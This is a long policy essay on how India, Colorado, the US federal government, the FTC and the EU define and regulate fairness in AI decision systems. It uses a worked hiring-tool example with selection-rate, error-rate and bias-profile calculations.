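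The groups are also different in India, as are the clues to who belongs to them. Caste matters a great deal, and a surname can reveal it. Postcodes often indicate race in American cities, but they are less informative where slums and expensive houses share the same one. Owning a motorbike can be a sign of wealth in a village but not in Mumbai.

Indian law also has its own approach to fairness. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations, the quotas that the constitution allows for Dalits (the people whom the caste system treats as lowest), indigenous groups and others. A quota fixes a group's share of the places instead of its error rate. In the hiring example, group B gets 24 of the 69 recommendations. A quota of half would give it about 35, including at least 15 for people classed as unqualified in the records. Someone who believes in equalised odds would object, but a supporter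 of quotas might answer that the records reflect centuries of exclusion.

The other two findings concern power more than definitions. Interviewees said that developers treated Indians as test subjects and gave them little chance to complain, and that most Indian AI engineers were men from privileged castes. They also said that officials and journalists trusted AI too readily. For these reasons, Sambasivan and colleagues think replacing a Western definition of fairness with an Indian one could be "window dressing" if nothing else changed.

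The study is persuasive about caste, shared phones and quotas, where other sources confirm its facts. It is weaker on developers' attitudes, because most interviewees were advocates and researchers rather than members of the product teams they criticised. It also has no Western interviews for comparison, and some of the problems it reports, such as privileged engineers and poor redress, would be familiar in the United States too.

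Evidence from China complicates the contrast between Western and local ethics. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined papers by Chinese academics, 110 of which referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of those 110 cited European texts, including 40 that cited the EU expert group's guidelines. Only 28 cited Chinese government guidelines, fewer than the 37 that mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The scholars didn't necessarily agree with the texts they cited, but they evidently considered European ideas relevant to China. In Africa, Jobin and colleagues found no government texts in 2019, but governments there have since begun to issue them, and the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024.

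Human rights lawyers object to letting each culture define fairness for itself, because people harmed by local custom would then have nothing to appeal to. More than 180 states have already accepted the definition of racial discrimination in a 1965 UN convention. The definition covers distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's rights, so it includes unintended harm. The convention also permits temporary measures to help disadvantaged groups, which allows quotas without requiring every state to have them.

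This suggests that fairness principles can set a universal minimum but shouldn't require a universal metric. A single metric would be wrong for some uses, and in India it might be computed from records that don't accurately describe people. A minimum that prohibits unjustified exclusion, whether intended or not, is compatible with both equalised odds and quotas. Sambasivan and colleagues seem to want something similar, since they call for global approaches that reflect local needs while accepting that some principles depend on context.

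Someone has to interpret even a minimum standard. The 1965 convention lists "descent" among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, and the UN committee that monitors it decided in 2002 that this includes caste. The Indian government disagrees. India's constitution bans caste discrimination, so the dispute is more about whether outsiders may judge how well India protects Dalits than about whether Dalits deserve protection.

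## What happens when governments define fairness in opposite ways?

Norland and Westmark could tolerate their disagreement because each regulated its own territory, but the US government and Colorado regulate the same companies. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on private companies' use of AI. In April 2026 the federal government moved to join a lawsuit against the law, and Colorado passed a replacement in May, before the original was due to take effect. Both governments said they opposed discrimination, but they disagreed about whether a system discriminates if it applies the same rule to everyone and one group does much worse under it.

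### Colorado's duty of care

In April 2024 federal agencies still shared most of Colorado's view. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several other agencies said in a joint statement on automated systems that existing law applied to AI as it does to other practices. They also warned about data that are unrepresentative or carry over past discrimination. In its part of the statement, the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, repeated its warning that a company might break consumer law by using a tool with a discriminatory impact.

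Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's act the next month. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group of individuals" because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The definition covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It exempts systems that a company uses solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to enlarge a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

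The act required "reasonable care" from developers and from the companies that deploy their systems. It applied to AI that makes or substantially influences decisions in areas such as employment, education, lending, housing and healthcare. Developers would have had to tell their customers how they tested for algorithmic discrimination and what they did to reduce it. They would also have had to inform the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused such discrimination. Deployers would have had to assess each system every year, give people reasons for unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

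The act set no fairness metric or threshold for any of these duties. The hiring tool with 100 applicants in each group, whose four-fifths ratio is 53%, would not automatically have broken the law, because the definition covers only "unlawful" impact. That word probably brought in the business-need defence from US employment law, but the act did not say so explicitly.

Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He objected that laws against discrimination generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated results. That was only partly right, because US employment law has covered unintended disparate impact since *Griggs* in 1971.

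### The federal government changes its definition

Donald Trump reversed the federal position after returning to office in January 2025. In April, he ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. His July order on "woke AI" requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that can distort their answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, in its pictures. Vendors may still build value judgements into a model if users can readily see them.

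In December, order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* quotes the order's objection to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order singled out Colorado's act, alleging that the act forces models to "produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

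The picture of the pope and the Colorado act raise different problems. A picture that shows an eighteenth-century pope as a woman is wrong, and anyone can check that. A hiring recommendation is a prediction of how an applicant would perform, and the employer never learns how most rejected applicants would have done, so calling the adjusted recommendation "false" assumes the original was true.

### What xAI and the Justice Department argued

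xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Its main argument in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is that designing a model is a form of speech. The company says it builds Grok to follow evidence without regard to ideology, and that the act would force it to promote Colorado's views on fairness instead. To comply, it might have to reweight its training data or add new guardrails. One published technique that it cites would put "she worked as an engineer" into the data next to "he worked as an engineer".

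This argument works better for some uses of Grok than for others. A rule on how Grok may answer questions about history would look a lot like control of speech. But when an employer uses Grok to rank CVs, the ranking helps decide who gets a job, and the law has long regulated hiring decisions, even when employers express them in words.

xAI also calls the act too vague to follow. It asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. It asks which kinds of diversity count. These are fair questions, because each violation could bring a $20,000 penalty and the attorney general would have both interpreted the act and enforced it. The complaint is less convincing when it says the act targets "raw statistical imbalances", because it passes over the word "unlawful".

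The complaint also describes existing law in two ways. In one place it says that civil rights statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination, so Colorado could have relied on them without regulating speech. Elsewhere it says that the same kinds of statute already prohibit discriminatory outcomes, so the act would add little. If those statutes do cover outcomes, the laws xAI prefers already include the idea it attacks in Colorado's act.

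The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department claimed that the act compelled discrimination, because a company can prevent disparate impact only by treating people differently according to race or sex. It also claimed that the diversity exemption permitted companies to discriminate on purpose.

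The hiring tool illustrates the department's concern. To pass the four-fifths rule without recommending fewer people from group A, the developer would have to recommend 36 people from group B, at least 16 of them unqualified. The simplest way to do this is to lower the cut-off score for group B alone. A man from group A could then be refused an interview while a man from group B with the same score gets one, which is a clear case of disparate treatment.

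The two plaintiffs define fairness somewhat differently. xAI emphasises accuracy, as do some practitioners who equate accuracy with fairness, while the Justice Department emphasises equal treatment of individuals. These ideas can conflict because using race or sex sometimes makes a prediction more accurate, but an employer that used either for that reason would still be treating people unequally.

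### What the act's supporters can answer

Supporters of disparate-impact law can reply that lowering one group's cut-off is only one way to narrow a gap, and that it is legally risky. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination also included unlawful differential treatment, so it might have covered a separate cut-off for group B.

A developer can often narrow the gap between groups with a change that applies to everyone. Suppose the hiring tool deducts points for time out of work, which turns out to be unrelated to how well people work. The developer removes the deduction for all 200 applicants. The tool becomes more accurate and recommends four more qualified people from each group, for a total of 49 from group A and 28 from group B. But the ratio rises only from 53% to 57%, and the employer would have to justify the rest of the gap.

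The Justice Department could answer that the developer looked for the deduction because of its effect on group B, so race still influenced the decision. *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, gives some support to this objection. It also gives some support to the developer's reply, because the Supreme Court said that federal employment law lets an employer consider how to give all races a fair chance while it is designing a test. A developer who removes a useless rule before release is in a much better legal position than one who changes the scores afterwards.

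The department's stronger point is that the act might have encouraged unequal treatment even though it did not require it. A company that fears lawsuits may find it cheaper to equalize outcomes across groups than to prove in court that its tool measures the right things. Nobody has enforced the act, so how often this would have happened is unknown.

The exemption is unclear about which ways of expanding a pool it protects. If an employer uses AI to find suitable people at colleges where it has never recruited, more people can apply and no existing applicant is removed from consideration. Lowering the score group B needs to get an interview also expands a pool, but if the number of interviews is fixed, some other applicants will miss out on one. Supporters could defend outreach much more easily than lower cut-offs, and a clearer exemption would have weakened the Justice Department's second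 claim.

### Colorado drops the definition

The court paused the lawsuit almost as soon as the federal government joined it. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for the case's deadlines to be suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), and the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) agreed on April 27. The state will not penalise violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. Bloomberg Government describes this as a pause for the whole law, whereas Cooper and colleagues describe it as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI.

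Polis signed the replacement on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad bipartisan support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) omits the term "algorithmic discrimination" and drops the duty of care, the diversity exemption and the annual assessments.

The new act instead regulates what companies disclose and what they offer people they reject. From January 1, 2027, developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses, training data, limitations and known risks. Deployers must tell people when a system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

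Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take less than half of one full-time position.

Colorado's legislature dropped its special definition of discrimination by AI, but a company that discriminates is still liable under the state's other laws, which apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The new act directs courts to divide the fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contracts in which one of them agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination, so a vendor can't use a contract to make its customers pay for its own discriminatory design.

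Read literally, the new act repeals the old duties only on January 1, 2027, although they were due to apply from June 30, 2026. The pause in the lawsuit has made this discrepancy less important.

The case seems to be on hold until Weiser adopts the new rules. xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and it can amend its complaint. The replacement act requires him to adopt the rules by January 1, 2027, and if he adopts them that day, xAI's request is due by January 29. xAI's argument about viewpoint will be harder to make against the replacement act, which takes no position on diversity. But xAI also argued that the state may not compel even factual disclosures, and that objection could apply to the new act too. No court has yet decided whether Colorado's original definition was constitutional.

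### The FTC and the suppression of accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a different standard, based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that steer a system's outputs towards undisclosed aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the agency's example of a company that trains its model to correct for "historical injustices" in a factual answer but still presents that answer as the best available. The policy would not cover ordinary hallucinations, because they result from technical limits rather than a decision to mislead.

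The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that steering may be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's "recently revised" act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency considers such a law invalid to the extent that it conflicts with Section 5.

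Colorado was an odd choice by then. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the state had already repealed the rules at the centre of the federal complaint. Their replacement does not require anyone to change an output. State discrimination laws that cover disparate impact would still create some of the pressure the FTC describes, but so does federal employment law, which an agency's policy statement cannot repeal.

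A company can avoid the charge of deception by telling users what its system prioritises. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) says the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes such a notice as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and Colorado's law. This weakens the FTC's claim to override the state, because it is hard to argue that two laws conflict when a company can obey both by adding a notice. The agency could still argue that the state law frustrates federal policy, but that case is harder to win.

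The statement also fits hiring tools less well than chatbots. Employers buy hiring tools, and many want the vendor to check for disparate impact because they fear being sued. These employers expect the adjustment, so the vendor has not deceived them. The rejected applicant has different interests, but she did not buy the tool and may have no expectations about how it works.

Public comment on the statement closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it. In August the agency went further and abandoned disparate-impact cases. In little more than two years, it had reversed its position, from warning companies in 2024 about tools with discriminatory impacts to warning them in 2026 about undisclosed efforts to reduce those impacts.

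### Objections to the FTC's proposal

The State Attorneys General (2026), who enforce consumer law in their own states, were among those who objected to the FTC's position. They share its concern about accuracy but reject its premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. They also think the FTC misunderstands how state and federal consumer law fit together.

A complaint filed in March 2025 by the Colorado branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) illustrates the point about neutrality. A deaf Indigenous woman seeking a promotion at the software company Intuit had to take an automated video interview. She was turned down, and the feedback advised her to practise active listening. Intuit and the interview vendor, HireVue, denied wrongdoing. If the ACLU's account is right, the software's unaltered output was inaccurate, and making it work for deaf speakers would have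 made it both fairer and more accurate.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signers argued mainly that the FTC's proposed policy would make the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, violating the First Amendment. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". EFF and its co-signers also argued that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and feared that such a vague policy would let officials informally pressure AI companies.

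These are close to the arguments xAI made against Colorado. In both disputes, critics say a government is using a vague rule to impose its own view on what a model says. Someone who accepts the objection to the term "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado's law should at least worry about "accuracy" on contested subjects. The cases differ because the FTC would let a company say what it likes if it discloses this to users, while Colorado's original act imposed a duty that companies could not avoid by notifying users.

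Even people who want a single national AI policy have a reason to prefer an act of Congress to an agency policy statement. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) comes from a free-market think tank, and its co-author Adam Thierer had urged Congress in 2025 to pause state AI laws. An act of Congress could override those laws outright. In a policy statement, an agency mostly tells companies how it reads a statute, and courts are free to read the statute differently.

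### One hiring tool under each set of rules

Suppose a vendor sells the hiring tool to an employer in Denver, knowing that the ratio of selection rates is 53% and that the error rates are equal. The vendor's obligations would depend on which rules applied.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the vendor would have to do | Does the 53% ratio matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal employment law | In force, with little federal enforcement against disparate impact | Help the employer show that the tool measures what the job requires | Yes, if a rejected applicant sues |
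| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced, never enforced | Take reasonable care, document its tests and remedies, report probable discrimination | Yes, as a warning sign |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Applies from January 2027 | Document uses, data, limitations and known risks | Perhaps, as a known risk |
| FTC's proposed statement | Proposed | Tell users if it has traded accuracy for another aim | No, but adjusting it might |
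| July 2025 order | In force for language models that federal agencies buy | Nothing, for a private employer | No |

If the vendor leaves the tool unchanged, it faces little risk from the FTC, but a rejected applicant from group B could still sue the employer and perhaps the vendor. If the vendor lowers the cut-off for group B, the FTC would want a notice. That notice would not resolve the Justice Department's objection, because disparate treatment is unlawful even when disclosed.

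Removing the useless deduction for employment gaps is the safest choice under all of these rules because it makes the tool more accurate, applies to everyone and slightly narrows the gap between groups. The governments' definitions conflict only over the gap that remains after the vendor has made all such improvements, which for this tool is most of the original gap.

### How much did the definition matter?

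The definition shaped the federal challenge. The Justice Department's case rested entirely on disparate impact and the diversity exemption, and Cooper and colleagues note that its complaint did not mention the burden on other states. If the law had banned only disparate treatment and had no such exemption, the department could not have brought this case.

Cost and politics probably did more to cause the replacement. Weeks after the act was signed in 2024, Polis, Weiser and its sponsor announced they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, so that a new version would not drive business away. The legislature postponed it until June 2026. On March 17, 2026, a working group that Polis had convened proposed removing the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued more than three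 weeks later, so the proposal can't have come from the lawsuit. These dates come from xAI's complaint, which focuses on the act's critics, but they are matters of public record.

Federal pressure may still have contributed. The December order came three months before the working group's proposal, and Weiser thought the administration might withhold federal money from the state. But Colorado's leaders had asked for changes before Trump returned to office, when federal agencies still supported disparate-impact enforcement.

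xAI's behaviour elsewhere also suggests that the definition was not its only concern. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. That law is about transparency, not discrimination, and xAI opposed it anyway. Its Colorado complaint likewise included claims about interstate commerce that would have applied to many other state AI laws, however they defined fairness.

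Most likely, the cost of compliance and the fear of losing business made the act vulnerable, while its definition gave the federal government a reason and a legal argument for attacking it. Why the legislature removed the definition instead of narrowing it is less clear. Removing it both reduced companies' costs and avoided the constitutional dispute, and either could explain the choice.

This conflict also differs from the one Pant and colleagues had in mind. Colorado and the Justice Department understood each other's definitions well enough to argue about them in court, and engineers' ideas of fairness played no visible part. A definition limited to disparate treatment might have kept the federal government out of the case, but it would have excluded unintended gaps like the hiring tool's, a large part of what Colorado had set out to regulate.

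## Can rules about procedure replace a shared definition?

Colorado defined algorithmic discrimination but dropped the definition two years later. The European Union has a binding law on bias in AI, the AI Act, but no legal definition of fair AI. The Act mostly covers how companies should look for bias and what they should record. Governments can adopt rules like these without agreeing on what fairness is, and the rules can make a company state its own definition. But following the rules doesn't show that the definition is a good one, and there is little evidence yet on whether they make systems fairer.

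### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mentions fairness in its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a European law, but imposes no fairness requirement on AI systems or the companies behind them. The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer make this point in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text left it out. Other EU laws don't impose this requirement either. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data fairly, which is not the same as an AI system treating a person fairly.

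Davis and Schwemer expect any practical meaning that fairness gains under the Act to come from technical standards, or from duties that use related terms such as non-discrimination. The University of Copenhagen's *CIIR lunch seminar* gives an earlier version of their view, that fair AI works better as a policy ambition than as a legal standard.

The main duty on bias is in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, credit, education and welfare. It applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, providers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must also consider what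 they assume the data measure. For the hiring tool with 100 applicants in each group, that means asking why 50 people in group A and 20 in group B were labeled "qualified". If the label came from managers' ratings, it may partly measure the managers' preferences.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is about data more than decisions, and it doesn't name a fairness metric. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) suggests that the Act may refer to both traditional discrimination law and the fairness metrics of computer science, and tries to connect the two.

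Testing for bias often requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, whose use privacy law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets companies use such data if they strictly need it to find and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must control access to the data and delete it afterwards. The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment extends it to companies that use those systems and to other kinds of AI. It also bars other parties from seeing the data, which protects privacy but could make it harder for outside researchers to check the results.

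Article 10 does not bind the hiring tool's provider yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to July 27. The rules will now apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Lawmakers said they amended the Act partly because technical standards were late.

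### The draft standard on bias

Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was cited there on October 14, 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month.

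*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a draft from Germany's standards body, DIN, covers bias in data and bias from design choices. According to its abstract, this includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. This wording gives companies a large say in which biases count as a problem. For instance, a vendor that never thought about applicants' accents might not list accent bias as unwanted. But the abstract doesn't limit the standard to unwanted biases, and Article 10 covers prohibited discrimination whether or not the vendor objects to it.

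Napolitano describes what the draft asks of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the error tolerances before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The provider must test both the data and the system's output. The draft recommends but doesn't require tests of real-world outcomes, such as who gets hired. It also acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every bias metric at once.

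Microsoft already asks its teams for something similar in its Responsible AI Standard. Unlike that standard, prEN 18283 will have a law behind it, and companies outside Microsoft will use it.

### A bias profile for the hiring tool

The Charter's list of protected grounds is longer than most. It covers sex, ethnic origin, disability, age and sexual orientation, but also language, property and birth (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*). A careful provider would consider all of these, but some are hard to check because the data is missing. Employers' records, for example, seldom show who owns property.

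Suppose A and B are ethnic groups, and the provider identifies three risks for group B. The tolerances below are invented because each provider sets its own.

| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | Result for A and B | Within tolerance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool overlooks qualified people | True positive rate | Gap of at most 5 points | 80% and 80% | Yes, as measured |
| Its recommendations are less reliable | Positive predictive value | Gap of at most 10 points | 89% and 67% | No |
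| Few people get an interview | Ratio of selection rates | At least 0.8 | 0.53 | No |

With these base rates, no tool that finds at least half of the qualified people in each group can stay within all three tolerances. The provider has to relax a tolerance, drop a metric or not sell the tool. The provider could also have listed only the first risk, arguing that employers want to find qualified people, and reported a gap of zero.

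Fixing the tolerances in advance prevents one kind of fairness hacking, because the provider can't look at the results and then decide that a gap of 22 points is acceptable. But Simson and colleagues showed that merging groups or leaving out data can also change a score. To prevent that, the provider would also have to fix the groups and the test data in advance.

The draft's burden of proof is less obvious than its other parts but may turn out to be the most demanding. Napolitano writes that the provider has to show that a system is acceptable, instead of assuming so until someone proves otherwise. A small sample therefore counts against the provider, whereas in an ordinary significance test it would help, because chance could explain even a large gap.

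In the hiring tool, the measured gap in true positive rates is zero, but this rests on only 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.106

At the usual 95% level, the margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 21 percentage points either way, so the true gap could be well above 5 points. To cut the margin to 5 points, the provider would need about 17 times as many applicants, or 1,700 from each group. A large vendor could find that many for the main ethnic groups but probably not for every disability. The provider also has an incentive to set a looser tolerance, because at 25 points it could pass with the data it already has. A regulator reading a bias profile should therefore check whether the provider chose its tolerance to protect applicants or to suit its sample.

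### Other procedural rules

Several other bodies have written procedures for managing bias, but none of the procedures described here sets a universal limit on the gap between groups. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 comes closest to offering a choice of metrics. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (2023) lists equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, followed by steps such as identifying stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria.

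ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers how to treat unwanted bias in systems that predict a number or sort people or things into classes, as the hiring tool does. The process in the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791* (2024), starts with identifying stakeholders and their needs. *Standardised bias?* points out that this document is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

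A companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the Greek standards body ELOT. An Estonian guide, *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025), includes a workbook that can be filled in as a spreadsheet, so it may suit a small company better than a long standard.

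IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Teams that follow it keep a record of their decisions about bias, called a "bias profile", throughout a system's life. They also identify stakeholders early, check whether the data represent them, and watch for changes after release. Watching after release can catch problems that testing before sale would miss. For example, a hiring tool that treats two groups equally may stop doing so after a recession changes who applies.

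The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, bases its definition of fairness on data protection law. Its AI guidance, updated in 2023, defines fairness as using people's data in ways they would reasonably expect and not in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. The regulator warns that satisfying a fairness metric does not guarantee compliance with the law. Its definition is broader than the one in prEN 18283 because it also covers how an employer got the data. A hiring tool that secretly read applicants' private messages could have equal error rates and still be unfair by this standard. However, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues note that the GDPR does not specify which expectations are reasonable or which effects are justified.

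### What Facebook's definition missed

Two rulings on job adverts show how a company's idea of a good result can differ from an equality regulator's. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both cases followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. Global Witness did not target its adverts at either sex, but Napolitano reports that in France women made up 93% of people shown an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown one for mechanics.

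Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It told the regulator that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advert, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

Meta could state that aim as a fairness metric and do well on it. On a platform with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, for example, 20 women and 300 men might click on an advert for mechanics if they saw it. If the algorithm shows the advert to exactly those 320 people, women make up 6% of the audience. The algorithm still satisfies equalised odds perfectly if "interested" means "would click", because everyone who is interested sees the advert and nobody else does.

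This metric misses women who would make good mechanics but wouldn't click, perhaps because they have never thought of the job as open to them. It can also reinforce its own results. If the platform seldom shows women adverts for mechanics' jobs, it collects few clicks from them, which it then treats as evidence that they aren't interested. Article 10 mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

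Meta has a point that men and women differ in which jobs interest them, so a fair method might not produce an even split. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from interest and how much from the algorithm. But the comparison with magazines is weak, because anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman on Facebook can't see an advert the algorithm withheld from her and won't know she missed it.

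The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to place targeted job adverts. It is less clear whether the list covers a general advertising system that also delivers job adverts. If a company in Meta's position followed prEN 18283, it would find sex on the Charter's list and would have to choose and defend a metric. It might still choose clicks as the metric, but a regulator could then challenge that choice from the documents, without waiting for campaigners to buy adverts and count who saw them.

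### Who gets to check the choice

Napolitano first objects that the people a system affects don't see the choice of metric. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. European law gives people some rights to an explanation of a decision. It doesn't give them a right to know in advance which fairness objective the provider chose or how large a gap it accepts, so a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination before she could look for it.

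Publishing the profile could help, but employers in New York may have avoided publishing bad results for fear of lawsuits. As a compromise, a company could publish the groups, metrics, tolerances and reasons before testing, and give the full results to the regulator. It would have less to hide before testing because it would not yet know the results. Applicants and campaigners could still object to a tolerance they thought too wide, such as 25 points.

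She also objects that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. For hiring, credit, education and welfare, the Act generally doesn't require an outside audit before release. A provider can even conclude that its system is not high-risk. The hiring tool's provider couldn't use that exception, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. However, the provider would still assess its own compliance.

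Self-assessment is a serious weakness, but outside audits would not fully solve it, since New York's auditors also had a lot of discretion. The Act lets market surveillance authorities and public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, demand the technical documentation after release. How well this works will depend on whether these bodies have enough staff who can read a bias profile. A regulator also needs grounds for rejecting a metric, and a procedure that accepts any justified choice may not provide them.

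Companies may also have too much influence on the standard itself. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's ombudsman that big technology companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. The complaint concerned work that the European Commission had requested from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026) shows that the inquiry ended on November 25 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. People who will live with the standard have had trouble seeing how it was developed, though the outcome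 doesn't prove that companies captured the process.

### Why European judges don't use a fixed number

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell raised a different objection in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), arguing that no metric can match what European discrimination law requires. Under the rules on indirect discrimination, a court first asks whether a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If it does, the court asks whether the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Wachter and colleagues found that courts had not settled on one way to choose the comparison group or on how large a disparity must be to count. They value this flexibility because it lets judges adapt to the case.

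*Seymour-Smith* shows how flexible the law is, because it gives developers no fixed threshold to apply. The case concerned a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for long enough. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap was large enough to need justification, and then that the government had justified it.

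Wachter and colleagues propose that companies report one standard statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for judges. It compares a group's share of the people a system rejects with the group's share of those it accepts, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way.

| Applicants compared | Group B's share of those recommended | Group B's share of those not recommended |
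| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 24 of 69 (35%) | 76 of 131 (58%) |
| Qualified people | 16 of 56 (29%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Unqualified people | 8 of 13 (62%) | 72 of 117 (62%) |

The hiring tool shows a large disparity among all applicants, but none once the comparison accounts for qualifications. The case would therefore depend on whether the employer's record of who is qualified is a legitimate basis for comparison. The judge can't use the software to settle that question, but can see from the table that this is the point in dispute.

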